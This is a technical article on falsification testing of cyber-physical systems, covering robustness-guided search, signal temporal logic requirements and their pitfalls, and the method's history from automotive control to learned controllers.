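# Falsification of cyber-physical systems: searching for requirement violations, from automotive control to learned controllers

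## What falsification is and when it is used

Falsification is a method of testing cyber-physical systems, such as engines, aircraft and pacemakers, in which software controls a physical process. The tester writes down a requirement that the system should always meet, and a computer searches for conditions under which the system breaks it. The search normally runs on a simulation. Engineers use falsification when they would like a mathematical proof that the requirement holds but the system is too complicated for the tools that produce such proofs.

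Falsification is used mostly at the design stage. Engineers usually write equations for the physical parts, design the control software, and then state their assumptions about the surroundings, such as the wind, the driver or a patient's meals (Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*). A computer can simulate all of this together under conditions that would be expensive, dangerous or, when a patient is involved, unethical to create in reality. Testing and verification take up a significant share of the development effort (Kapinski, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2016, *Simulation-Based Approaches for Verification of Embedded Control Systems*). Yet simulating a design under a handful of chosen conditions gives no guarantee about the rest, a weakness that Toyota's powertrain engineers acknowledge (Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues, *Challenges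 of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*). Falsification also uses simulation, but a search algorithm chooses the conditions.

### The example: an automatic transmission

The example throughout is a small system, a simulated car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. It began as a demonstration for Simulink, a graphical language for building and running simulations, and MathWorks' *Model an Automatic Transmission Controller* gives its equations. *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) modified it slightly and proposed it as a standard problem for testing and verification tools.

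The physical process, or plant, consists of the engine, the gearbox, the torque converter that connects them, and the vehicle. Differential equations describe how torque passes through these parts and how fast the car accelerates. The controller is the software that picks the gear. Every 40 milliseconds it reads the throttle and the vehicle speed and compares the speed with a threshold that depends on the throttle and the current gear. In second gear at 25% throttle, for example, the threshold for shifting up is 30 mph. The controller shifts only after the speed has stayed past the threshold for a set number of readings, so that a noisy signal does not cause needless gear changes.

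The system is a closed loop because the gear affects the torque at the wheels, the torque affects the speed, and the controller uses the speed to choose the next gear. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations*, explain the difference between open-loop and closed-loop systems with a clothes dryer. An open-loop dryer stops when a timer runs out, even if the clothes are still wet, while a closed-loop dryer measures how dry the clothes are.

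The driver is outside the loop and supplies the two inputs, a throttle position between 0 and 100 and a brake value between 0 and 325. The driver may press both pedals at once. The outputs are the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the gear. The car always starts at rest, and nothing in the model is random, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

Each of these quantities varies over time and is called a signal, and the signals from one run form a trace. In a run that MathWorks describes, the driver opens the throttle to 60%, eases it to 40% over fifteen seconds and then opens it fully to overtake. The gearbox shifts up at about two, four and eight seconds. When the driver accelerates to overtake, the gearbox drops back to third, engine speed jumps from about 2,600 to about 3,700 revolutions per minute, and the car reaches roughly 100 mph before the gearbox returns to fourth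 at 21 seconds.

### The problem and the search loop

Suppose the requirement is that the car must stay at or below 120 mph for the first 20 seconds. Testers write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals and time. Call the requirement φ and the model *M*. Given an initial state *x*₀ and an input signal *u*, the model returns an output signal *y* = *M*(*x*₀, *u*). Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define two tasks on this footing:

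- Verification: prove that for every permitted *x*₀ and every permitted *u*, the resulting trace satisfies φ.
- Falsification: find some permitted *x*₀ and some permitted *u* for which the resulting trace violates φ.

An input that solves the second task, together with its trace, is a counterexample. The transmission has only one initial state, so the search is over *u* alone. That space is still very large, because throttle and brake could take any value at any instant. Testers reduce it by letting the search set the inputs only at a few moments, called control points. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and interpolates the values in between. Each candidate input is then a list of ten numbers.

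With the brake off, full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 mph within the 20 seconds. The car passes 120 mph shortly after that, which the requirement permits, so this candidate satisfies it. Full throttle at all seven points takes the car to 120.2 mph at the 20-second mark, so this candidate is a counterexample.

To search for such inputs, a falsification tool repeatedly proposes a candidate, simulates it and scores the trace, using the scores so far to choose the next candidate. The score is the robustness, a number that is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails, and whose size gives the margin. Here the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds, so the near miss scores about 0.4 and the counterexample about −0.2. The tool stops at the first negative score or when it reaches its limit on simulations.

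Formally, the tool tries to minimise ρ(φ, *M*(*x*₀, *u*)) over *x*₀ and *u*, where ρ is the robustness. It does not need the true minimum, since any value below zero is a violation. Nejati and colleagues used hill climbing, which is about the simplest search there is. It starts from a random input, changes the input's values by random amounts, keeps the new version if it scores lower, and repeats this up to 150 times. The search depends on the score because a pass or fail result would not distinguish 119.6 mph from standing still.

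### Why not prove the requirement instead?

A proof would cover every input at once, and any engineer would rather have one. Part of the difficulty is a theorem.

In the transmission, speed changes continuously while the car is in one gear, and the gear changes in discrete jumps. The usual model of such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, differential equations for each mode, and rules for when it may jump between modes. The reachability problem is to determine whether the automaton can get from its initial states to a given set of states. If that set consists of the forbidden states, say "over 120 mph before 20 seconds", solving the reachability problem settles whether the requirement holds.

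No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it reaches a given mode. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved this in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* by showing that a hybrid automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. Marvin Minsky had shown in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it will eventually halt. Mitra explains the construction in *Reachability analysis*. A clock with the value *k*₁(*k*₂/*k*₁)ⁿ represents the counter value *n*, where *k*₂ is smaller than *k*₁, so adding one to the counter means multiplying the clock by *k*₂/*k*₁. The automaton can do this with variables that run at different speeds, because a variable that starts at zero and runs at rate *k*₂ for *c* seconds ends up at *k*₂ times *c*. Dividing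 by *k*₁ works similarly. The machine's halting instruction corresponds to one mode of the automaton, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the automaton reaches that mode could also tell whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

Henzinger and colleagues showed that reachability is undecidable even for automata with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. They also found a class of automata for which an algorithm exists, but each variable in them must reset whenever its law of motion changes, and a car's speed does not reset when the gearbox shifts.

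The theorem rules out a method that works on every model, but verification tools can often prove a given requirement for a given model. They do this by computing a set that is sure to contain every state the system can reach. If the set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the set may also contain states the system cannot reach. In *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, Maler recalls a cartoon from an early meeting on hybrid systems in which a control engineer calls a problem trivial and a computer scientist replies that it is undecidable. Maler, who worked on such questions, came to think the early decidability results were somewhat misguided from a practical point of view.

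Verification also faces practical obstacles. The transmission model has only 69 blocks and two continuous state variables, but its lookup tables greatly enlarge the space that a verification tool has to cover, and its switching depends on the state, the inputs and time. In 2015, Hoxha and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could verify its requirements. Industrial models are often much bigger, and may contain third-party code or functions such as sines and exponentials that are hard to translate into logic.

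Nejati and colleagues compared falsification by hill climbing with QVTrace, a commercial model checker that translates a model and a requirement into logical constraints and looks for a proof or a violation. An aerospace and defence company supplied eleven Simulink models and 92 requirements, and planted faults of kinds it had met before. QVTrace was clearly the better tool where it could finish. It proved 41 requirements, in less than a second each on average, while a single run of the search took almost six minutes and could prove nothing. But the search found 40 violations, including all 23 that QVTrace found.

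Five of the 17 violations that the checker missed were in an aircraft autopilot, which it could not translate. It could handle a version without wind, in which discrete steps replaced some of the continuous calculations, but a proof about that version doesn't show how the aircraft behaves in wind. The other twelve violations happened after the limited number of time steps that the checker could check for those requirements. In a model of two connected tanks of liquid, it found no violations of eight requirements within its limits, which were all below 270 steps, while the search found violations at around 500 to 1,000 steps.

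A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training instead of a hand-written control law. Like the gear-shift software, it reads the plant's state and commands the plant, but its behaviour is encoded in numerical weights that an engineer cannot readily interpret. Verification tools can prove properties of small networks by analysing those weights. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this, so testers have to treat them as black boxes. Falsification can still be used because it needs only a system that accepts inputs and produces traces.

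### Random testing, monitoring and estimates of risk

Random testing also needs only a black box. It draws each input without regard to earlier results, which is a greater handicap when failures are rarer. The yearly ARCH-COMP competition for falsification tools includes it as a baseline, with ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, record that random testing never broke the 120 mph limit, while CRLFal, a tool that learns from its earlier simulations, broke it in all ten runs after about 31 simulations on average. On another requirement, that the engine stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds, random testing found a violation in every run and needed fewer than 20 simulations on average, so a more elaborate search is unnecessary there.

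Runtime monitoring checks traces against the same kind of requirement but does not choose the inputs. Inside a falsification tool, a monitor usually scores the whole trace after the simulation ends. On a working car or power plant, it has to keep up with events. Maler argues that it should often look for signs of an approaching violation, so that the alarm comes while there is still time to steer a quantity away from its limit. Falsification has no such deadline because the violations occur in simulation.

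Falsification also ignores how likely an input is. Corso and colleagues distinguish it from two related tasks, finding the most probable failure and estimating how often failures occur, which both need a model of how probable each disturbance is. A falsifier will accept any input within the permitted ranges, whether the driver holds the throttle open for 20 seconds or presses both pedals in a strange rhythm.

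### Finding a violation and failing to find one

A search that finds a violation is much more conclusive than one that finds none. The requirement must hold for every permitted input, so a single valid counterexample proves that the model violates it, however long the search took and however crude the algorithm was. Physical models are useful approximations, as Maler stresses, so a counterexample in which the model exceeds 120 mph does not prove that a real car would.

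A search that finds no violation does not by itself prove that the system meets its requirement. Keeping the throttle fully open is enough to break the speed limit, yet ten runs of random search, each with 1,500 simulations, found no violation, and neither did ten runs each of two purpose-built tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA. Drawing even a statistical conclusion from a failed search requires further assumptions about how the search chose its inputs or how the system behaves between the inputs it tested.

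## How the method grew out of automotive and control testing

Falsification needs a search algorithm and a score for how close each run came to a violation. Software testers had the search algorithms by the 1990s, but they had to invent their own scores for the behavior of physical systems. In the 2000s, researchers in control theory and logic worked out how to calculate the score from the requirement. Around 2010, they combined this score with random search and released tools that could test almost any Simulink model.

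### Evolutionary testing at DaimlerChrysler

On the software side, search-based testing grew out of a method that Miller and Spooner published in 1976. Much of the later work aimed to make a program execute a particular line of code, and Korel introduced the branch distance for this purpose in 1990. The *ATAC State of the art document*, a survey from the European research programme ITEA, explains how it works. Suppose a line runs only if *a* is less than *b*. If *a* is 7 and *b* is 4, the branch distance is 3 plus a constant, and a search can try to reduce it to zero by changing the program's inputs. The tester doesn't have to design the distance measure, because it follows from the condition in the code.

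DaimlerChrysler took up search-based testing in the late 1990s. One early use was to search for inputs that made a program run as slowly as possible, with running time as the score. Neither running time nor branch distance helps much in testing whether a car can park itself without a collision.

Joachim Wegener of DaimlerChrysler and Oliver Bühler took on that question in 2003. They ran the software of an automatic parking system in simulation and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose inputs such as the size of the parking space and the car's position relative to it. The algorithm scored each scenario higher the closer the car came to a collision. It then made new scenarios by combining and randomly altering the best ones, and repeated this over many generations.

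"Closest" can be measured in several ways, however. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, Bühler and Wegener (2004) compared a score based on distance, which ITEA describes as the shortest distance to any collision point during the manoeuvre, with one based on an area. The search converged faster with the area, and Bühler and Wegener judged it an efficient way to find errors in the system. The car and the danger were the same in both cases, so the speed of the search depended on how the testers measured a near miss. Testers could not tell that an area would work better just from the requirement that the car must not hit anything.

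Bühler and Wegener went on to test a brake assistant in 2005. By then, premium cars contained 50 to 70 software-based systems, according to their *Evolutionary functional testing* (2008), which presents two case studies where evolutionary testing found faults. Extending the method to all those systems would have meant designing a score for each function, and perhaps comparing several scores per function.

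### Growing trees of test runs

Control researchers wanted to test hybrid systems whose reachable states they could not compute. In the mid-2000s, several groups borrowed the rapidly-exploring random tree, a technique roboticists use to plan a robot's route around obstacles.

For the automatic transmission, the tree would start from a single state, with the car at rest. The algorithm picks a random combination of vehicle speed, engine speed and gear, and finds the closest state in the tree. It simulates the car from that state for a short time, using pedal positions that bring the car nearer to the random target, and adds the resulting state to the tree. As it repeats this, branches spread through the state space. If a branch reaches a forbidden state, the path from the root to that state gives the inputs that led there.

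In 2005, Kim, Esposito and Kumar pointed out in *An RRT-Based Algorithm for Testing and Validating Multi-Robot Controllers* that a route planner can usually steer the robot, whereas a tester who controls only the disturbances typically cannot steer the system wherever the search requires. The system can then reach only a small part of the state space. For example, no driver can get the simulated car to 100 mph in first gear, because the controller shifts up long before that, but a simple tree algorithm will keep choosing such targets and growing towards them. In *Adaptive Sample Bias for Rapidly-exploring Random Trees with Applications to Test Generation*, Kim and Esposito worked on a version that adapts where it draws its random targets.

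Dang and Nahhal soon applied the trees to analogue and mixed-signal circuits in *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation*, mainly because the trees tend to cover the state space well. In *Hybrid Systems*, Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2009) presented HyDICE, a program for systems with a huge number of modes. It searches for violations and does not try to prove that there are none. A discrete search looks at which modes can follow which and picks promising directions, and a motion planner then tries to find an actual trajectory that goes that way. They tested HyDICE on a simulated robotic system with more than a million modes.

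Tree methods have two drawbacks for car makers' testing. First, the simulator must be able to stop in a given state and later resume from it, so, as Corso and colleagues point out, the methods can't be used when the tester has no access to the state. Second, the early tree methods looked for forbidden states, while many requirements concern the order and timing of events. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a requirement that if a temperature rises above 10 degrees and stays there for a minute, it must then fall below 10 degrees within two minutes and stay there for half an hour. Whether a temperature of 12 degrees violates this requirement depends on what happened before.

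### Calculating the score from the requirement

Logicians already had a language for such requirements. In 1990 Koymans introduced metric temporal logic, which describes the timing of signals that are either true or false. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic, whose formulas can compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, such as a speed with 120 mph. A program could now check a simulation trace against a written requirement, but the result was still only yes or no.

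A pass/fail result doesn't show how close a signal came to violating a requirement. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) plot two signals under the requirement that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy it, but the second does so by such a small margin that a little random noise is enough to make it fail.

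Their remedy was to measure how far a signal is from failing. They define the distance between two signals as the largest gap between them at any moment:

ρ(*s*, *s*′) = sup over *t* of *d*(*s*(*t*), *s*′(*t*))

If a signal satisfies the requirement, its robustness degree is its distance from the set of signals that violate the requirement. For the 120 mph limit, this is the margin between the car's highest speed and the limit. Fainekos and Pappas also gave rules that work through a formula piece by piece and produce a number that is never larger than this distance. Testers can therefore compute a score from the written requirement and don't need to design one separately.

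Early work on robustness aimed to show from a few signals that a requirement holds, not to find violations. If all runs from nearby initial states stay within a distance δ of one simulated run, and the robustness of that run is greater than δ, then all of the others satisfy the requirement too. One simulation is therefore enough to verify a whole set of initial states. The early work also used robustness to decide whether a circuit's output could have broken a requirement between two measurements. Falsification instead looks for the run with the lowest robustness.

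Hand-made scores remained common in the testing of driver-assistance systems, and Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2019) explain in *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* how they can go wrong. For example, a search for the run with the smallest gap to the car in front can miss violations of a safe-distance requirement, because the safe distance depends on speed. Suppose it is 8 metres in slow traffic and 60 metres on a motorway. A 10-metre gap in slow traffic is then acceptable and a 40-metre gap on the motorway is not, but the search would prefer the run with the 10-metre gap.

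Hauer and colleagues recommend subtracting the safe distance from the gap at every moment and taking the lowest result, which is 2 for the first run and −20 for the second. This value is the robustness of the requirement that the gap must always exceed the safe distance. A falsification tool would have calculated it from the formula, so the tester would not have needed to notice the problem.

### The first general tools

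In 2010 Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan, Fainekos and others used robustness to guide a search. Abbas and colleagues present a more developed version, a Monte Carlo method that takes a random walk through the possible initial states and input signals. At each step it simulates a new candidate and compares its robustness with that of the current one. The rule for moving to the new candidate makes inputs with low robustness come up more often, over a long walk, than those with high robustness. Each step is a complete simulation, so the method never has to stop and resume a run partway through.

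One example from Abbas and colleagues was the automatic transmission, which other researchers had used as a test problem in 2003. The brake stayed off, and the search varied the throttle over 30 seconds. The requirement was that the car always stay under 120 km/h or the engine always stay under 4,500 revolutions per minute. A counterexample therefore has to exceed each limit at some point in the run, and the search found one. Across the group's experiments, the guided walk falsified requirements more consistently than uniform random sampling.

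The method is also useful when a design is correct. A search that finds no violation can return the run with the lowest robustness among those it tried, which shows the engineer where the safety margin is smallest. Abbas and colleagues suggest using it even on requirements that are already proved, since a proof that the car stays under a speed limit does not show whether the margin is 30 km/h or 0.3 km/h.

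Two toolboxes made the approach available beyond its developers. Alexandre Donzé released Breach in 2010, at about the time he and Maler defined robustness for signal temporal logic. S-TaLiRo, which includes the Monte Carlo method, followed in 2011. In both, the user supplies a model, the permitted inputs and a formula, and the tool searches for an input that makes the model violate the formula.

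Researchers soon applied the tools to systems other than vehicles. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe work on the artificial pancreas, which measures the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. Too much insulin can push glucose below 70 mg/dl, and too little can let it rise above 180. Patients use the device around the clock with no expert watching. Sankaranarayanan's group first tested a controller it had rebuilt from published descriptions. It later tested a controller that had been through outpatient trials and shuts off the pump when it predicts low glucose.

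### How car makers took it up

Car makers already had commercial tools for generating tests, three of which Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan review. Reactis Tester and Simulink Design Verifier are designed to exercise as much of the controller's logic as possible, but without the plant. TestWeaver is designed to cover the states of the system, but the user has to divide the inputs into steps and pick out the most important variables. These tools mostly check simple properties that the user codes by hand, such as bounds on a signal over a fixed period. Falsification could test the closed loop against requirements with much more complicated timing.

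Toyota was the car maker most involved in the published research. In 2012 Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, working with two Toyota engineers, showed that S-TaLiRo could falsify typical functional requirements for automotive control systems once someone had written them in temporal logic. But industrial requirements are often vague, and sometimes nobody has written them down. In 2013 Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia used falsification to work out what the requirement might be. Their program starts from a template with blanks, such as "the speed always stays below *x*", and fills in the tightest value of *x* that fits the simulations so far. It then tries to falsify the resulting requirement, loosens the value after each counterexample, and stops when it can find no more. They tried it on a transmission and on an industrial model of an engine's air path.

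Academic groups also needed realistic models, which companies are usually reluctant to publish. In 2014 Toyota engineers released a powertrain benchmark of three fuel control models of differing complexity, with requirements in signal temporal logic. The controller has to keep the ratio of air to fuel close to a target while the driver moves the pedal, because the catalytic converter cleans the exhaust well only near that ratio. Hoxha and colleagues proposed their transmission requirements in 2015. A year later Toyota researchers published ST-Lib, a library of ready-made formulas for faults that control engineers readily recognise, such as overshoot, spikes and slow settling.

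This activity shows that some industrial engineers found the method worth developing, but it provides little evidence about everyday practice. ITEA's survey of search-based testing across the software industry concluded that the technique was far from a regular part of companies' testing.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

A separate line of work in aviation added the likelihood of a failure to the score. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is its intended successor. No such system can prevent every collision, because two pilots can defeat any advice if they manoeuvre in unlikely enough ways. Such a counterexample is of little use to the designers, who need to know about failures that might really happen.

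In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X with a method that they called adaptive stress testing. It searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near mid-air collision, which Corso and colleagues define as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Corso and colleagues also give a general score for searches of this kind. Let *c*(*x*) be the safety score of a sequence of disturbances *x*, with a failure whenever it falls below a threshold ε, and let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of the sequence. The search then minimises

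- *c*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) ≥ ε
- −*p*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) < ε

The search looks for increasingly dangerous situations until it finds a failure, and then looks for more probable failures.

Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in encounters with one other aircraft and with several. Their search found more of them than ordinary random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. But TCAS might fail in the same encounters, so these failures alone do not show whether ACAS X is an improvement on it. In later work, the group therefore ran both systems through the same encounters and searched for cases in which only one failed.

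### A yearly competition

By the mid-2010s several falsification tools existed, and their developers often tested them on different models with different limits on the number of simulations. In 2017 ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, started the ARCH-COMP competition, which included a falsification category. The transmission and Toyota's fuel controller became standard problems in the competition.

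The first neural-network controllers joined the benchmark set in 2019. One network holds a magnet at a chosen height above an electromagnet, and another regulates a steam condenser. The existing tools could run on both without modification.

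## Writing the requirement in temporal logic

A falsification tool calculates its score from the formula, so if the tester writes the wrong formula, the tool searches for violations of the wrong requirement. Engineers usually start from a sentence in English, which the tester has to translate into signal temporal logic (STL) without changing its meaning. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan point out that many companies call the English sentence a requirement and use "specification" for a high-level description of the controller's code.

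### The grammar

The simplest STL formulas compare a signal with a number, such as *v* < 120 for the vehicle speed *v*. Larger formulas combine these comparisons with "not", "and" and "until". In slightly different notation, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give the grammar as

φ ::= ⊤ | *f*(*s*) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[*a*,*b*] φ₂

The bars separate the options. The symbol ⊤ is always true, and *f* is any function that turns the signal values at one moment into a number. The comparison *v* < 120 is written as ¬(*v* − 120 ≥ 0). "Or" and "if" don't require new operators, because φ₁ ∨ φ₂ is short for ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), and φ₁ → φ₂ is short for ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂.

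A formula is true or false at a particular time *t* in a trace. The formula φ₁ U[*a*,*b*] φ₂ is true at *t* if φ₂ is true at some moment between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*, and φ₁ is true at every moment from *t* until then. Two more operators follow from "until":

- F[*a*,*b*] φ, "eventually", is ⊤ U[*a*,*b*] φ. It means that φ is true at some moment in the window.
- G[*a*,*b*] φ, "always", is ¬F[*a*,*b*] ¬φ. It means that φ is false at no moment in the window.

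A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

### Four translations

Khandait and colleagues list the formulas that the ARCH-COMP competition uses. The speed limit, AT1, is G[0,20] (*v* < 120). By the definition of "always", this is the same as ¬F[0,20] (*v* ≥ 120), so a counterexample is any run in which the speed reaches 120 mph in the first 20 seconds.

Requirement AT51 is that when the gearbox shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. If *g*₁ means that the car is in first gear, an obvious attempt is G[0,30] (*g*₁ → G[0,2.5] *g*₁). But this applies at every moment in first gear, including the last one, so the car could never shift up. The rule should apply only at the shift itself, when the car is not yet in first gear but is about to be. STL has no operator for "the next moment", so the competition defines ◦φ as F[0.001,0.1] φ, which means that φ is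 true at some point in roughly the next tenth of a second. The formula is then

G[0,30] ((¬*g*₁ ∧ ◦*g*₁) → ◦G[0,2.5] *g*₁)

The formula may depend on a shift just after 30 seconds and on the gear as late as 32.6 seconds. The competition requires simulations of at least 33 seconds for this model.

AT6a is a conditional requirement. If the engine speed ω stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 mph for the first four:

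(G[0,30] ω < 3000) → (G[0,4] *v* < 35)

To violate the requirement, the driver must reach 35 mph within four seconds and keep the engine below 3,000 rpm for the full 30 seconds. A driver who reaches 35 mph in time but revs the engine past 3,000 rpm at 29 seconds satisfies the requirement.

AFC27 concerns Toyota's fuel controller. After the driver suddenly opens or closes the throttle, the controller has one second to bring the ratio of air to fuel back to within 0.8% of its target, and must then hold it there for four more seconds. "Suddenly" needs numbers. With θ as the throttle angle in degrees and μ as the relative deviation from the target, the competition uses

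- rise = (θ < 8.8) ∧ F[0,0.05] (θ > 40)
- fall = (θ > 40) ∧ F[0,0.05] (θ < 8.8)
- G[11,50] ((rise ∨ fall) → G[1,5] (|μ| < 0.008))

### Five kinds of requirement

Most requirements follow a few patterns. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of nine systems with conventional and learned controllers and sorts their requirements into five categories. One system, an adaptive cruise control, holds a car at a set speed *V* unless the gap *d* to the car in front gets too close to the safe distance *D*.

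| Category | Cruise-control requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S1, hard safety | G[0,50] (*d* ≥ *D*) | The gap is never unsafe |
| S2, soft safety | G[0,50] (*v* ≤ *V*) | The car should not exceed the set speed |
| S3, steady state | F[0,50] G[0,40] (*d* ≥ *D* + 0.2) | The gap settles at a comfortable size for 40 seconds |
| S4, resilience | G[0,50] ((*d* < *D* + 0.2) → F[0,1] (*d* ≥ *D* + 0.2)) | If the gap gets too small, it recovers within a second |
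| S5, liveness | F[0,50] (*v* ≥ 1) | The car moves at some point |

S1 and S2 have the same form, but a single violation of S1 is a safety problem, while for S2 the engineers measure how large the violations are. Patterns can also be combined, as S3 and S4 are in the requirement for the competition's neural network that levitates a magnet. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target position, it must begin a stay of at least one second within the tolerance in the next two seconds.

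A parked car meets every requirement except liveness (S5). Its speed is below the set speed, and the gap only grows as the car in front drives away. A learned controller could end up with this behaviour if its training punished unsafe gaps much more heavily than slow driving, and a falsifier that checked only the first four requirements would find no violation. Song and colleagues included S5 to catch such passive controllers, though none of theirs turned out to be passive. The competition's pacemaker has a similar pair of requirements. It may pace the heart at most 15 times in ten seconds, but a dead pacemaker would also meet that limit, so it must also reach a count of at least eight.

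But the cruise-control version of S5 is weak. A car satisfies it by creeping forward once, or by already moving at time 0, even if it then brakes and never moves again. A stricter version would require the car to hold a speed near *V* for some time when the road is clear.

Progress requirements also need a deadline. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must eventually visit the break room. No finite simulation can show a violation, because the robot might still go later. If the robot must get there within ten minutes, a ten-minute simulation is enough to show a violation.

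### How formulas go wrong

A grammatical formula can be useless. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the requirement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

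F[0,30] ((*v* > 100) → G[0,20] (*v* > 100))

Every possible trace satisfies this. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false, and "eventually" needs only one such moment. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the implication is true at time 0. A falsifier would use its entire budget and report no violation, even for a car that never moved. The respondent needed F[0,30] G[0,20] (*v* > 100).

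Other formulas are sound but can hold in a run without testing the controller. AFC27 is true whenever the driver avoids sudden throttle changes, however badly the fuel controller behaves. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and passing runs in which the throttle never jumps are little evidence that the controller works. Dokhanchi and colleagues detect it by checking each trace against a second formula stating that the triggering condition never occurs, which for AFC27 is G[11,50] ¬(rise ∨ fall). The developers of the falsification tool ATheNA instead tried to prevent it by adding a hand-written score for AFC27 that pushes the search towards a low throttle value between two values above 40 degrees, so that the throttle jumps.

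Time windows go wrong when an operator ends up on the wrong side of a bracket. An example in *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concerns two signals. If *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, *x*₂ must "decrease 0.5" for the next 30 seconds, counting from the first time *x*₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula there is

F[10,150] (*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (*x*₂ < 0.5)

But the 30-second window in this formula starts at time 0. If *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula limits *x*₂ during the first 30 seconds of the run, not after the crossing. The formula also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5. Moving both parts inside one "always", as in G[10,150] ((*x*₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (*x*₂ < 0.5)), starts the window at the crossing, but it also starts a new one at every later moment when *x*₁ is above 0.2.

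An engineer may notice a misplaced time window when the tool returns a counterexample that shows acceptable behavior, such as a high *x*₂ at five seconds. Real violations that the formula no longer covers are harder to notice.

Finally, a requirement may have the right structure but an arbitrary number. Another of the competition's requirements for the fuel controller is that the ratio stay within 0.7% of its target from 11 to 50 seconds. For the same Toyota model, Song and colleagues set the hard safety limit at 20%. A steady deviation of 5% would violate the first requirement and satisfy the second. The car's result is just as sensitive to the 120 mph limit, and simulating the car cannot show which limit is right. Full throttle exceeds 120 mph by 0.2 mph, so a limit of 121 would remove this counterexample, while a limit of 119 would turn the earlier near miss at 119.6 into a counterexample.

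### Can people spot the mistakes?

Researchers often claim that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this claim on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 formulas that constrained a team in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. For each formula, they decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

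On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. Some formulas appeared as symbols, some as indented English and some as decision trees, but the format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors.

Participants were usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. They may have stopped thinking once they found one winning plan. That is a problem for testers, who need to notice when a formula allows bad behaviour. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

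In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) then had some of their 55 participants work out example routes before answering. One group also had software that checked whether each route satisfied the formula. Overall accuracy was 65%, but this time there were only two possible answers. Working out routes made no significant difference to accuracy.

Both experiments tested how well people, mostly novices, read formulas in an unfamiliar game, so the percentages may not apply to control engineers. Writing formulas may well be harder than reading them. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that students and researchers showed many misconceptions when translating English into formulas but tended to do well when translating formulas into English. That study used an older logic without real-valued signals.

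Software can catch some mistakes. Dokhanchi and colleagues checked 87 formulas that volunteers had produced with a graphical editor. Five were either impossible to satisfy or always true. Nine had a redundant part, and five more had a part that made no difference to the meaning. For the task about staying above 100 for 20 seconds, one volunteer produced F[0,30] (*v* > 100) ∧ F[0,20] (*v* > 100), where the first half follows from the second. The other 68 passed but could still be wrong, because the checks don't compare a formula with what the volunteer meant. The misplaced window in the *x*₁ example would pass all three checks.

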